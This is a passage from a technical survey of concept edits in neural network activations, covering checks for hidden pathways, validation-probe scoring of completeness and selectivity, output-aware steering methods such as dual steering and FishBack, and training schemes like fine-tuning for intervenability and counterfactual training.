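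Grant and colleagues recommend comparing the units active after an edit with those active on natural inputs. This check catches u₃ in their circuit and the second unit in Makelov and colleagues' small network. It misses the flip through u₁, the broken cancellation in (1, 3, 1, 1) and the edit that joined gender to plural verbs, because every unit stays within its normal range in all three. It can also raise false alarms, since a newly active unit may have no effect on the output.

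Removing the disconnected part of the direction would catch the edit that joined gender to plural verbs. Only the unit for number would remain, and it is −1 in both sentences, so copying it would change nothing. This works so well because the later layers ignore gender completely, which may not be true of a real model.

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which route an edit took, so it is hard to tell how well any check works. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, but some edits activated them. An edit used the wrong route if it gave the expected answer only with the pathways on. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

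Plausibility at the edited layer was a poor guide to which route a successful edit used. Liu and Chen measured how often a successful edit that used the wrong route was further from the natural activations than one that used the right route. Chance would be 50%. With two common measures of distance, the figure was 21–46% on the pronoun task, so the wrong-route edits tended to be closer to the natural activations. The figure never exceeded 62% on either task.

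Their own check forces each unit in later layers back into the range it has on natural inputs with the same output, then measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. Unlike a simple comparison of active units, this ignores unusual activity that doesn't affect the answer. When the planted pathways pushed units out of their normal range, the check ranked a wrong-route success as more suspicious than a right-route one 82–100% of the time. When the pathways kept every unit in range, the figure fell to 39–70% on the three larger models. Moving the later activations closer to natural ones before applying the limits raised it to 73–85% in some settings, but no version worked reliably.

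Liu and Chen also tested a procedure from Grant and colleagues that looks for dormant changes. It takes the part of an edit that departs from nearby natural activations, adds it to other natural activations and checks whether any output changes. The same ranking score was 87% in one setting and 23% in another. The procedure can detect changes only in the contexts that the tester includes. For example, in the circuit with the final layer, a test that kept c below 0.75 would never produce the label C.

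As further checks, the experiments on nonlinear mappings suggest repeating an edit on a network with random weights and testing it on inputs that differ substantially from those used to find it. If the edit also works on the untrained network, its success on the trained one is poor evidence about what that network learned. But an edit that fails on the untrained network could still use a hidden pathway that appeared during training. An edit can also work on new inputs without using the network's normal computation. Makelov and colleagues tested the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block on new names, objects and sentence patterns, and it still had its effect.

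Optimising edits against the output made them much more likely to work through pathways the network doesn't normally use. When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that pushed units out of range, 81–100% of its successful edits on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in the later layers reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%. Probe-guided edits aren't optimised against the output, so they may use hidden pathways less often, but Liu and Chen didn't test them.

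The planted pathways were also built to have strong effects, so these percentages don't indicate how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the directions that normally carry the singular–plural distinction, but it still found edits that changed the verb. About 30% of those edits depended on units outside their normal range. The check is unreliable for pathways that keep every unit in range, so the true share of edits that use hidden pathways could be higher in all of these models.

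## Does the edit change only the concept it names?

An edit can work through pathways the network normally uses and still change concepts it wasn't meant to change. If an edit meant to raise "fierce" in the bear photograph's activation also raises "brown", the label may change to "grizzly bear" because of the colour. To interpret the new label, we need to know which concepts the edit changed, and by how much.

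We can't use the probe that guided the edit to check whether only the named concept changed. The search adjusts the activation until this probe outputs the requested value, so the output will match whether the activation now represents the concept or only triggers an error in the probe. In the same way, AlexNet's label "ostrich" was not evidence that the altered photographs showed an ostrich.

### Scoring edits with a second set of probes

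Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, scored edits with separately trained "validation probes". They edited BERT's activations for sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model should prefer "locks" to "lock". The edits were meant to switch the number of the subject ("boy") between singular and plural without changing the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys"), which doesn't affect the verb.

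The sentences came from Wikipedia. Canby and colleagues used 40% of them to train the guiding probes, another 40% to train the validation probes and the rest for testing. The two concepts are slightly correlated. In the test sentences with such a noun, the noun is singular about 86% of the time after a singular subject and 71% of the time after a plural one. Canby and colleagues removed this correlation from the validation probes' training data so that a probe for one concept wouldn't partly detect the other. They left it in the guiding probes' data because researchers often can't remove such correlations in practice.

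For an edit that gives a yes-or-no concept a new value, completeness is the probability that the validation probe assigns to that value. Selectivity is

S = 1 − |p′ − p| / max(p, 1 − p),

where p and p′ are the validation probe's probabilities for the other concept before and after the edit. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. Reliability combines completeness C and selectivity S in a harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either of them is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its completeness is close to zero, and so is its reliability.

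The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. The first three methods are gradient-based attacks on a nonlinear probe. INLP and RLACE are designed to remove the concept, so their completeness is highest when the validation probe gives "singular" and "plural" equal probability.

| Method | How it edits | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
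|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | One step against a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Projected gradient descent | Many small steps against a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | A combination of attacks on a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | Pushes the activation across the boundaries of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
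| RLACE | Removes directions chosen against the best linear probe | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Canby and colleagues tested the gradient-based methods with limits from 0.005 to 5 on how much any unit could change. As the limit grew, completeness approached 1 and selectivity fell. Reliability peaked at a limit of 0.112, close to the 0.1 that Davies and colleagues had used. Even at that limit, the edits changed the reading for the unrelated noun by about 60% of the maximum possible.

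The edits changed the output most at higher limits. Before any edit, BERT preferred the correct verb 98.6% of the time. The gradient-based edits reduced this accuracy most when completeness was nearly perfect and selectivity had dropped well below its value in the table. A researcher who chose the limit that changed the output most would therefore also get more side effects.

Projected gradient descent is usually a stronger attack than the fast gradient sign method, yet it had lower completeness at the same limit. This may be because it fits the guiding probe's own errors more closely. Another possible reason is that the fast gradient sign method moves every unit by the full amount allowed in its single step, while projected gradient descent may move some units less.

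The ranking also depended on the layer. The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may store the concept less linearly in its earlier layers.

### How independent is the second probe?

The validation probes were trained on different sentences from the guiding probes, so the two are unlikely to share errors that come from one particular sample. But both were trained on natural activations of the same layer, and an edit may move an activation into a region with no natural activations, where neither had any training data.

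In the earlier Gaussian example, the shortest edit ended at (10.1, 10.1), far from both classes. A second probe trained on new data would have almost the same weights as the first, so it would give the concept a probability of about 88% there, as it does for the mean of the class that has the concept. Completeness would therefore be 0.88, even though such an activation practically never occurs. A more powerful probe wouldn't help, because no classifier is more accurate than the linear one for these two distributions.

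Research on attacks also suggests that two probes will share errors. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, studied attacks on inputs. They found that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together, and that two models share a significant fraction of the directions in which an attack works. According to Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attacks on hidden activations usually fail to transfer to another network, because the same direction has a different role there. In a layer of 768 units, if a second network computes the same function but with randomly rotated activations, the best attack on the first has on average only about 3% of its effect on the second. Attacks could transfer when the activations of two networks were closely aligned. Two probes on one layer receive exactly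 the same activations, so an edit that exploits one may well exploit the other.

Canby and colleagues acknowledge that their validation probes were not trained on edited activations, which they think may explain why the removal methods scored so badly. INLP, a removal method, was far less reliable than AlterRep, though both use the same linear classifiers. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so natural activations can't train a probe to recognize that number has been removed. A large gradient-based edit might cause a similar problem, so a low selectivity score can be as misleading as a high completeness score. The probe's reading for "keys" could change because the activation is unlike anything in its training data, even if the network still treats the noun as plural.

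Choosing the most accurate validation probe doesn't solve this, even on natural inputs. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) explains why. Let T be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the food. A probe that computes T and a probe that computes T + 0.5N both rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't. But only the second probe's output changes when an edit changes whether the review praises the food.

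Klein found the same problem in probes on two language models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, using the restaurant reviews that Abraham and colleagues collected. In the probes' training data, the verdicts on food and service agreed 90% of the time. Klein tested the service probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one. Rewriting only what a review said about the food moved their scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service on the smaller model, and by 25% to 63% on the larger one. When the training data had no such correlation, the range for the most accurate probes on the smaller model fell to 2% to 28%.

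These results support Canby and colleagues' decision to remove the correlation from the validation data, but researchers can do this only for concepts they have labelled. The probes that guide the edits are also vulnerable to such correlations. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that a probe can hardly avoid using features correlated with its concept, and that methods that use such a probe to remove the concept therefore fail.

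### When other concepts should change

Perfect selectivity is sometimes the wrong goal. Suppose an X-ray shows nothing unusual and an edit is meant to add a fracture. One probe detects fractures and another detects any abnormality. A fracture is an abnormality, so the outputs of both probes should rise. An edit that raised only the first would score perfectly on selectivity despite producing a contradictory result, and a correct edit would score lower.

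Causal links are harder to judge. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) treats age and education as causally linked, so a counterfactual that gives someone a higher degree should also make them older. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), over a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age. *FCx* (2026) still requires age to rise with education.

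*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) disagrees. On this view, setting someone's education by intervention cuts its link to its causes, including age, so age can stay the same. The two positions suit different purposes. For an applicant who wants advice on getting a loan, age should change too, because she will be older by the time she has the degree. A researcher who wants to know how the bank's model uses education should hold age fixed, unless that produces an implausible person, such as an 18-year-old with a doctorate. Even then, anything the edited concept influences should change, as education could when Toker and colleagues changed an applicant's gender.

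Other concepts occur together without either one causing the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the overlap between toxicity and negative sentiment may be inherent, since toxic text is usually negative. It contrasts this with the link between gender and profession in word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives something close to "nurse". An edit that makes a text less toxic should probably make it less negative too, but an edit that changes a person's gender shouldn't change their job.

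Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that a method can't both remove a concept completely and preserve the rest of an activation's content if the two are statistically linked, because part of that content then reveals the concept. They varied the strength of the link in a simulation and found that weak links did correspondingly little harm, both when their method removed the concept and when it gave the concept a new value.

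To separate such links from damage, we need to know how much the other concept should change, which we can measure with matched inputs. If adding a fracture to real X-rays raises the swelling reading by 0.2 on average, and an edit raises it by 0.5, the extra 0.3 is probably damage. In Canby and colleagues' sentences, the expected change is zero, because a writer can change the subject's number without changing the other noun. The correlation between the two nouns' numbers is also too weak to explain a selectivity of 0.40, so most of that loss probably came from the edit itself or from applying the validation probes to unfamiliar activations.

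In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the correlation between concepts. They generated sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small language models. Two of the labels, such as positive sentiment and science, had a correlation of 0.1 in one version of the data and 0.9 in another. For each concept, they edited the learned feature that tracked it best and used probes on the model's final layer to measure every concept.

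They measured selectivity differently, as the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on all the others. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects together usually outweighed the intended effect. The intended effect was larger for a few concepts, with a highest score of 1.29. A stronger correlation between concepts in the data used to find the features reduced selectivity in only two of six comparisons, so that correlation doesn't explain most of the side effects. The language models might have learned associations between these concepts from ordinary text. Damage from the edits is also plausible, because each one set a feature to five times its highest value in the training data.

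### Choosing an edit by its effect on the output

Most of the edits so far limit side effects by keeping the change to the activation small. Two methods from 2026 instead search for the edit that gives the concept its new value while changing the rest of the network's output as little as possible. Both apply to models that turn an activation into a probability for each possible output, as a language model does for the next word.

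Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, work with the final activation, λ. Each word y has its own vector γ, and its probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ). The usual way to strengthen a concept is to add the probe's weights to λ. Their method, dual steering, first averages the vectors of all the words, weighted by their probabilities. It adds a multiple of the probe's weights to this average, then finds the activation that produces the new average. In practice it takes many small steps Δλ, each of which solves

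Cov(γ) · Δλ = ε · β,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors under the current probabilities, β is the probe's weight vector and ε is a small number. When the model is almost certain of the next word, this equation may have no solution, so Park and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

Their example is the sentence "He is my", which could continue with "father", "mother" or "friend". An edit from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". As a made-up illustration, let the vectors for "father", "mother" and "friend" be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the probe's weights be (1, 0). Both edits in the table make "mother" six times as likely as "father".

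| | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Weights added to the activation | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Weights added to the average word vector | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With these vectors, the entries of the average word vector are the probabilities of "mother" and "friend". Dual steering changes it from (0.1, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.3), so the probability of "friend" stays at 0.3.

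Park and colleagues prove that the edit changes the off-target part of the output no more than any other edit with the same probe score. The proof assumes that the concept's probability can be separated from everything else in the output, and that the probe stays accurate at every point the edit reaches. They concede that the probe isn't guaranteed to be accurate away from its training data.

The experiments compared dual steering with ordinary steering on a language model with 4 billion parameters and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with text. The results show off-target change as curves, with no single figure for the overall reduction. Dual steering generally preserved the rest of the output better, though ordinary steering did nearly as well for several concepts when it used the mean difference between activations. One edit was meant to turn a request for a photo of a cat into a request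 for a photo of a dog. Partway through the edit, ordinary steering ranked a picture of both animals first, but dual steering didn't.

Dual steering works only at the final activation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the idea to earlier layers. A small shift δ at an earlier layer changes the final activation by about Jδ, where the matrix J contains the derivatives of the layers in between. The resulting change in the word probabilities, measured by a standard quantity called the KL divergence, is approximately

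½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ,

where H is the covariance of the word vectors. They call G the pullback Fisher metric. The shift changes the concept's score by q·δ, where q = Jᵀβ. If the score should change by ρ, the shift that changes the output least is

δ = ρ · G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q).

This is the formula for the smallest edit in standard deviations, with G⁻¹ in place of the covariance of the activations. It penalises shifts that change the output, rather than shifts that are unusual among natural activations as the earlier version did. Wang and colleagues again stabilise the inverse with a small constant and repeat the calculation as the activation moves.

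They tested three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", and compared methods only when both had reached the same probability for the new form. They measured off-target change as the KL divergence over all words outside the concept. The table gives each alternative's median off-target change as a multiple of FishBack's. It excludes the deepest layer tested in each of the two larger models.

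| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five existing steering methods | 1.4–6.5 | 2.2–3.5 | 1.8–3.6 |
| The best of the five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| The same procedure with straight-line distance | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

On GPT-2 Small, FishBack reduced off-target change by about 30% to 85% compared with the individual methods. The last row shows the effect of the distance measure alone, which reduced off-target change by 23%, 44% and 59%. In the deepest layers of the larger models, the advantage over straight-line distance was no longer statistically significant.

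### Selective edits can still be attacks

Low off-target change makes it less likely that an edit just disrupted the network, since general damage would probably change many words, but it doesn't rule out an adversarial edit. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) describes attacks on image classifiers that flip chosen labels while holding all the others fixed, and notes that relationships between labels can expose these attacks. An X-ray labeled as showing a fracture but no abnormality would be suspicious for the same reason, so too few side effects can also be a warning sign.

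FishBack's low off-target change is also weak evidence about how it changes the output, because the method minimises almost the same quantity that Wang and colleagues measure. The guiding probe was a weak test of completeness for the same reason. Because G depends only on the output, a shift that barely affects the output is barely penalised, however far it moves the activation from natural ones. An edit that used a hidden pathway to raise "runs" and nothing else would look ideal by this measure.

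Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, guide the edit without a probe, arguing that a probe's boundary may not match the way the model uses the concept. To make a subject plural, they move the activation in the direction that most increases the model's score for "are" relative to "is". These edits were more reliable than those of earlier methods by Canby and colleagues' measures, on language models with 70 million and 8 billion parameters. But this kind of edit directly targets the output, as an adversarial attack does, and in the final layer it amounts to inserting the answer. An edit can therefore score high on reliability without changing what the model represents about the subject.

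Scoring a longer continuation would be a harder test. If an edit really made the subject plural, the model should also write "their" instead of "its" later in the sentence. Park and colleagues and Wang and colleagues scored their language models only on the next word, so they couldn't check for this necessary side effect.

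## Can training make concept edits meaningful?

Concept edits did not help the chest X-ray networks, which had learned without concept labels. Laguna and colleagues kept the edits the same and trained the downstream layers to give the right answer on edited activations. The edits worked after this training.

### Training on edited activations

They call the procedure fine-tuning for intervenability. It needs only a small validation set in which every example has a label and concept values. The researchers fit the probe q to this set, then freeze both the probe and the early layers h. For each batch of examples they:

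1. compute the natural activation z = h(x);
2. request the true values of half the concepts, chosen at random, and keep the probe's predictions for the rest;
3. search for the edited activation z′ in the usual way;
4. compute g(z′), compare it with the true label y, and adjust the weights of g to reduce the loss.

The name comes from the quantity they want to increase. With L as the prediction loss and E as the average over examples and requested concept values, intervenability is

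E[ L(g(h(x)), y) − L(g(z′), y) ].

Training on this formula alone would be risky, because a network could score higher by making its unedited predictions worse. Laguna and colleagues therefore start from the ordinary prediction loss and subtract β times the intervenability. The result to minimise is the average of

(1 − β) · L(g(h(x)), y) + β · L(g(z′), y).

They set β to 1 in their experiments, so the first term vanishes and g trains only on edited activations. Keeping h fixed also means they don't have to refit the probe every time the activations change.

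Because h and q stay fixed, a given photograph and set of requested values produce the same z′ before and after training. Training changes only how g responds to the edited activations, so they are no more plausible than before.

The earlier two-unit example shows what kind of change this is. The probe reads the sum of the two numbers, g outputs the first minus the second, and the shortest edit from (1, 1) to a reading of 4 gives (2, 2), where g still outputs 0. Suppose the right output is 2. With a squared-error loss of ½(g(z′) − 2)² and a learning rate of 1/8, one training step changes the weights of g from (1, −1) to (1.5, −0.5), and the edited activation now gives 2. The new weights are the old ones plus half of the probe's weights of (1, 1), so training added half the probe's reading to g's output.

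### Results on three kinds of data

On synthetic data where 30 concepts fully determined the label, tuned networks benefited from edits about as much as concept bottleneck models. The edits still had a clear effect with only 0.5% of the validation set, about 50 examples. When the label also depended on 90 withheld concepts, the tuned networks did better than the bottleneck models, which can't use anything outside their list of concepts. The tuned networks also outperformed bottleneck models on the animal photographs and the X-rays when users supplied true concept values.

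Training also changed the networks' predictions when no edit was made. The table gives a ranking score, where higher is better, and the Brier score, where lower is better. The Brier score is based on the squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes.

| Data | Measure | Original network | Tuned network | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Ranking | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.713 |
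| Synthetic | Brier | 0.460 | 0.285 | 0.410 |
| Animals | Ranking | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| Animals | Brier | 0.199 | 0.195 | 0.234 |
| X-rays | Ranking | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.765 |
| X-rays | Brier | 0.444 | 0.314 | 0.427 |

The lower Brier scores on the synthetic data and X-rays partly reflect better calibration, meaning that events the network gives a 70% probability happen closer to 70% of the time. Laguna and colleagues suggest that training on edits discourages overconfidence. But a bottleneck model built afterwards from the original network's activations also got this benefit without any training on edits, with Brier scores of 0.285 on the synthetic data and 0.301 on the X-rays.

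On a collection of bird photographs, however, tuning made the edits much more effective but noticeably worsened the predictions made without edits. Laguna and colleagues attribute this to a weak link between the concepts and the original network's activations.

The researchers also trained whole networks to predict the concepts alongside the label. On the synthetic data, this raised the probes' average score from 0.716 to 0.784, but edits still helped less than after fine-tuning for intervenability. Evidently, the downstream layers had to learn to respond to the edits, and making a concept easier to read from the activations was not enough.

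### How this differs from adversarial training

Adversarial training also searches for a change and then trains the network to give the right label despite it. Appachi Senthilkumar (2024), in *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, writes its objective as

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ of L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ is a change to the input no larger than some limit ε. The inner search looks for the change that does the most damage, and the outer one adjusts the weights to undo it.

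In fine-tuning for intervenability, the inner search looks for a change that fits the true concept values, regardless of the output. Such a change usually carries useful information about the label, so the network learns to use it. In adversarial training, the network instead learns to ignore changes that are meant to mislead it.

Adversarial training also has to search for a new attack whenever the weights change, because the most damaging δ changes with them. In intervenability training, the edited activation for a given request stays the same because it doesn't depend on g. This makes the procedure closer to adding labelled examples than to training against an attacker, and gives little reason to expect the tuned layers to resist attacks aimed at them.

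Adversarial training can also take place in hidden layers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes a version for language models. The method searches for a perturbation that pushes the model's activations towards agreeing with a statement that describes undesirable behaviour, then trains the model to reply that it does not agree. If the perturbation were a concept edit, successful training would stop the edit from working.

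Training a classifier to ignore small changes can make it ignore ones that matter. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) used a diffusion model to make small changes to images that altered their correct class. Adversarially trained classifiers performed very poorly on these images because they had become insensitive to such changes. Intervenability training has the opposite risk. Because it uses only true concept values, the tuned layers may come to rely too much on the probe's direction and make worse mistakes when a doctor enters a false finding.

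### Correcting predictions or explaining the original network

There are two ways to interpret an edit that works only after training. One is that the edit has become meaningful because the network has learned to use it. A unit in a concept bottleneck model stands for "bone spur" partly because the rest of the model learned to treat it that way. The other interpretation is that we can no longer learn anything about the original network from the edit, because the layers that respond to it are new.

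The two are compatible but suit different purposes. A hospital that wants radiologists to correct a model's mistakes can accept the first. It needs to know whether true findings improve the predictions for new patients and how much harm false ones do, and it can measure both on the tuned network without knowing how the old one worked.

Someone who wants to explain the original network can't use the tuned one instead. The edits didn't help the original X-ray networks, so an explanation based on the tuned ones would describe a dependence that the originals may never have had. Laguna and colleagues expect the training to strengthen a network's reliance on the concepts. They also propose measuring intervenability to find out whether a network uses a concept, but researchers have to do this before tuning.

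The results with cosine distance support this. Using cosine distance weakened the edits on the original networks, but after fine-tuning, these edits worked as well as those that used straight-line distance. If training can make either kind of edit work, an edit's success after training is poor evidence that the original network was already sensitive to it.

Even the names of the concepts could be partly arbitrary. Suppose that throughout training, every request for "fierce" moved the activation along the probe's direction for "timid", and vice versa. The edited activations would carry much the same information in a different code, and g could probably learn that code. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a control that researchers could adapt to test this. It randomly reassigns concept labels to units while keeping the number of concepts per image and the frequency of each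 concept the same. If a tuned network improved just as much with reassigned concepts, the improvement would not depend on which concept each direction represented.

The edits are more useful for a third purpose, explaining the tuned network itself, but they can still mislead. Many edited activations in the synthetic data lay outside the region of natural ones, so training could have built a hidden pathway, with the tuned layers responding one way to activations outside that region and another way to natural activations. Predictions made without edits also changed, which shows that tuning affected how the network processes natural activations, but not that it now uses the concepts when processing them.

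### Training on finished and unfinished counterfactuals

Training can also aim to make counterfactuals more plausible, and ordinary adversarial training sometimes does this. In Appachi Senthilkumar's experiments with handwritten digits, the strongest version reduced a measure of implausibility from 0.390 to 0.221 for counterfactuals that went well past the decision boundary. On housing data, it made counterfactuals near the boundary more plausible but those further away less plausible, and accuracy on unaltered data fell from 85.7% to 77.1%.

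Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, make plausibility part of the objective. During training, they repeatedly search for an input x′ that the current classifier assigns to a randomly chosen target class. A counterfactual is "mature" once the predicted probability of the target class reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Before that it is "nascent". The training objective is

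classification loss + λ₁ · D + λ₂ · A + λ₃ · R.

D compares a mature counterfactual x′ with a real example x⁺ of the target class. If M(x) is the classifier's raw score for that class, then

D = M(x′) − M(x⁺).

If the search turns a 0 into something that scores 5 for "8", and a real 8 scores 3, D is 5 − 3 = 2. Reducing D lowers the counterfactual's score and raises the real 8's, so later searches must produce something more like a real 8 to succeed. R penalises large positive and negative scores, which stops the classifier from reducing D without limit.

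A is the classification loss on a nascent counterfactual with its original label. A nascent counterfactual is the last step of a search at which no feature has changed by more than ε. The researchers use it as an adversarial example, so each search supplies both counterfactual and adversarial training data. Unlike Freiesleben, they define adversarial examples by the size of the change, not by misclassification. They assume that such a small change does not alter the true label, but the altered images in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* show that it sometimes does.

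They tested small networks on four synthetic data sets, four tables of real data about income, housing and credit, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table shows how much counterfactual training, compared with ordinary training, reduced the average distance between counterfactuals and real examples of the target class, and how much it reduced a measure of the difference between their distributions. The last column gives the share of searches that reached the target class.

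| Data | Reduction in distance | Reduction in distribution gap | Successful searches, ordinary → counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | 26% | 51% | 100% → 100% |
| Circles | 59% | 94% | 51% → 100% |
| Moons | 20% | No clear change | 100% → 100% |
| Overlapping clusters | No clear change | No clear change | 98% → 86% |
| Adult (income) | No clear change | 34% | 99% → 68% |
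| California Housing | 11% | 63% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit-card default | 10% | 50% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 100% → 94% |
| MNIST | 6% | No clear change | 100% → 100% |

On real data, the gains in plausibility are mostly modest by the distance measure, and they are measured only on successful searches. For Adult and credit-card default, around three in ten searches failed after counterfactual training, so part of the improvement could come from leaving out difficult cases. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that the training removes easy-to-reach, implausible solutions by design, and that longer searches would succeed more often.

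The gains in robustness were larger. On the real data, the researchers attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, changing each feature by up to 0.1. The accuracy of some ordinary networks fell almost to zero, while the counterfactually trained ones stayed much more accurate. Training with only D or only A also helped, but the full objective helped most consistently. Accuracy on unaltered data barely changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially.

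Counterfactual training changes the classifier but not the search for counterfactuals, so the search still shows what the classifier has learned. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, argues for this approach, warning that a narrow focus on plausible explanations can lead people to trust untrustworthy models. Similarly, if a network responds strangely to an edit in a hidden layer, replacing the edit with a more natural-looking one may hide a real fault.

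### What a version for hidden layers would need

In counterfactual training, the classifier being trained also guides the search for counterfactual inputs. In a concept edit, the probe guides the search, so training only the downstream layers can't make the edits more plausible. A hidden-layer version of counterfactual training would have to train the probe or the early layers.

Training the probe would turn its weights toward the difference between the class averages. In the earlier Gaussian example, the probe's weights are (1, 1), the average activation with the concept is (20, 0.2), and the shortest edit from (0, 0) to the same score ends at (10.1, 10.1). If D compares the probe's scores for these two activations, D starts at 0, but its gradient with respect to the weights is (−9.9, 9.9). A training step therefore raises the first weight and lowers the second. The gradient reaches zero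 when the weights lie along the difference between the class averages, because the shortest edit then ends at (20, 0.2).

This barely reduces accuracy in the example, but it could reduce it a lot in a real network. Sadeghi and Becker found that the mean difference was much worse than the best probe at recognising truthfulness and sentiment. Training the early layers could avoid the conflict by rearranging the activations until the best probe also gives plausible edits. The probe would then need refitting as the activations changed, which adds a third optimisation to the two that Laguna and colleagues already run. Both approaches also need natural activations with the requested values, and these don't always exist.

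Another problem is how a model should respond to unfinished edits. Counterfactual training teaches a classifier not to respond to the first part of the path to a counterfactual, while intervenability training teaches the downstream layers to respond to movement in the same direction. A combined method would need a point where the response should begin, perhaps the probe's threshold. A limit on the change to each unit is a poor way to set that point, because small changes to many units can add up to a large one.

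The probe would also have to find directions that the network uses. Emneby and colleagues measure this with an intervention loss, the average of

‖ỹ − t(c + Δ)‖²,

where ỹ is the output after an edit meant to change the concept from c to c + Δ, and t is a known rule that gives the correct output for each concept value. Training a probe to reduce this loss would penalise directions that predict the concept well but do nothing when edited. For most concepts nobody knows t. Even where someone does, the training would optimise edits for their effect on the output, and in Liu and Chen's experiments that kind of optimisation often led to hidden pathways.
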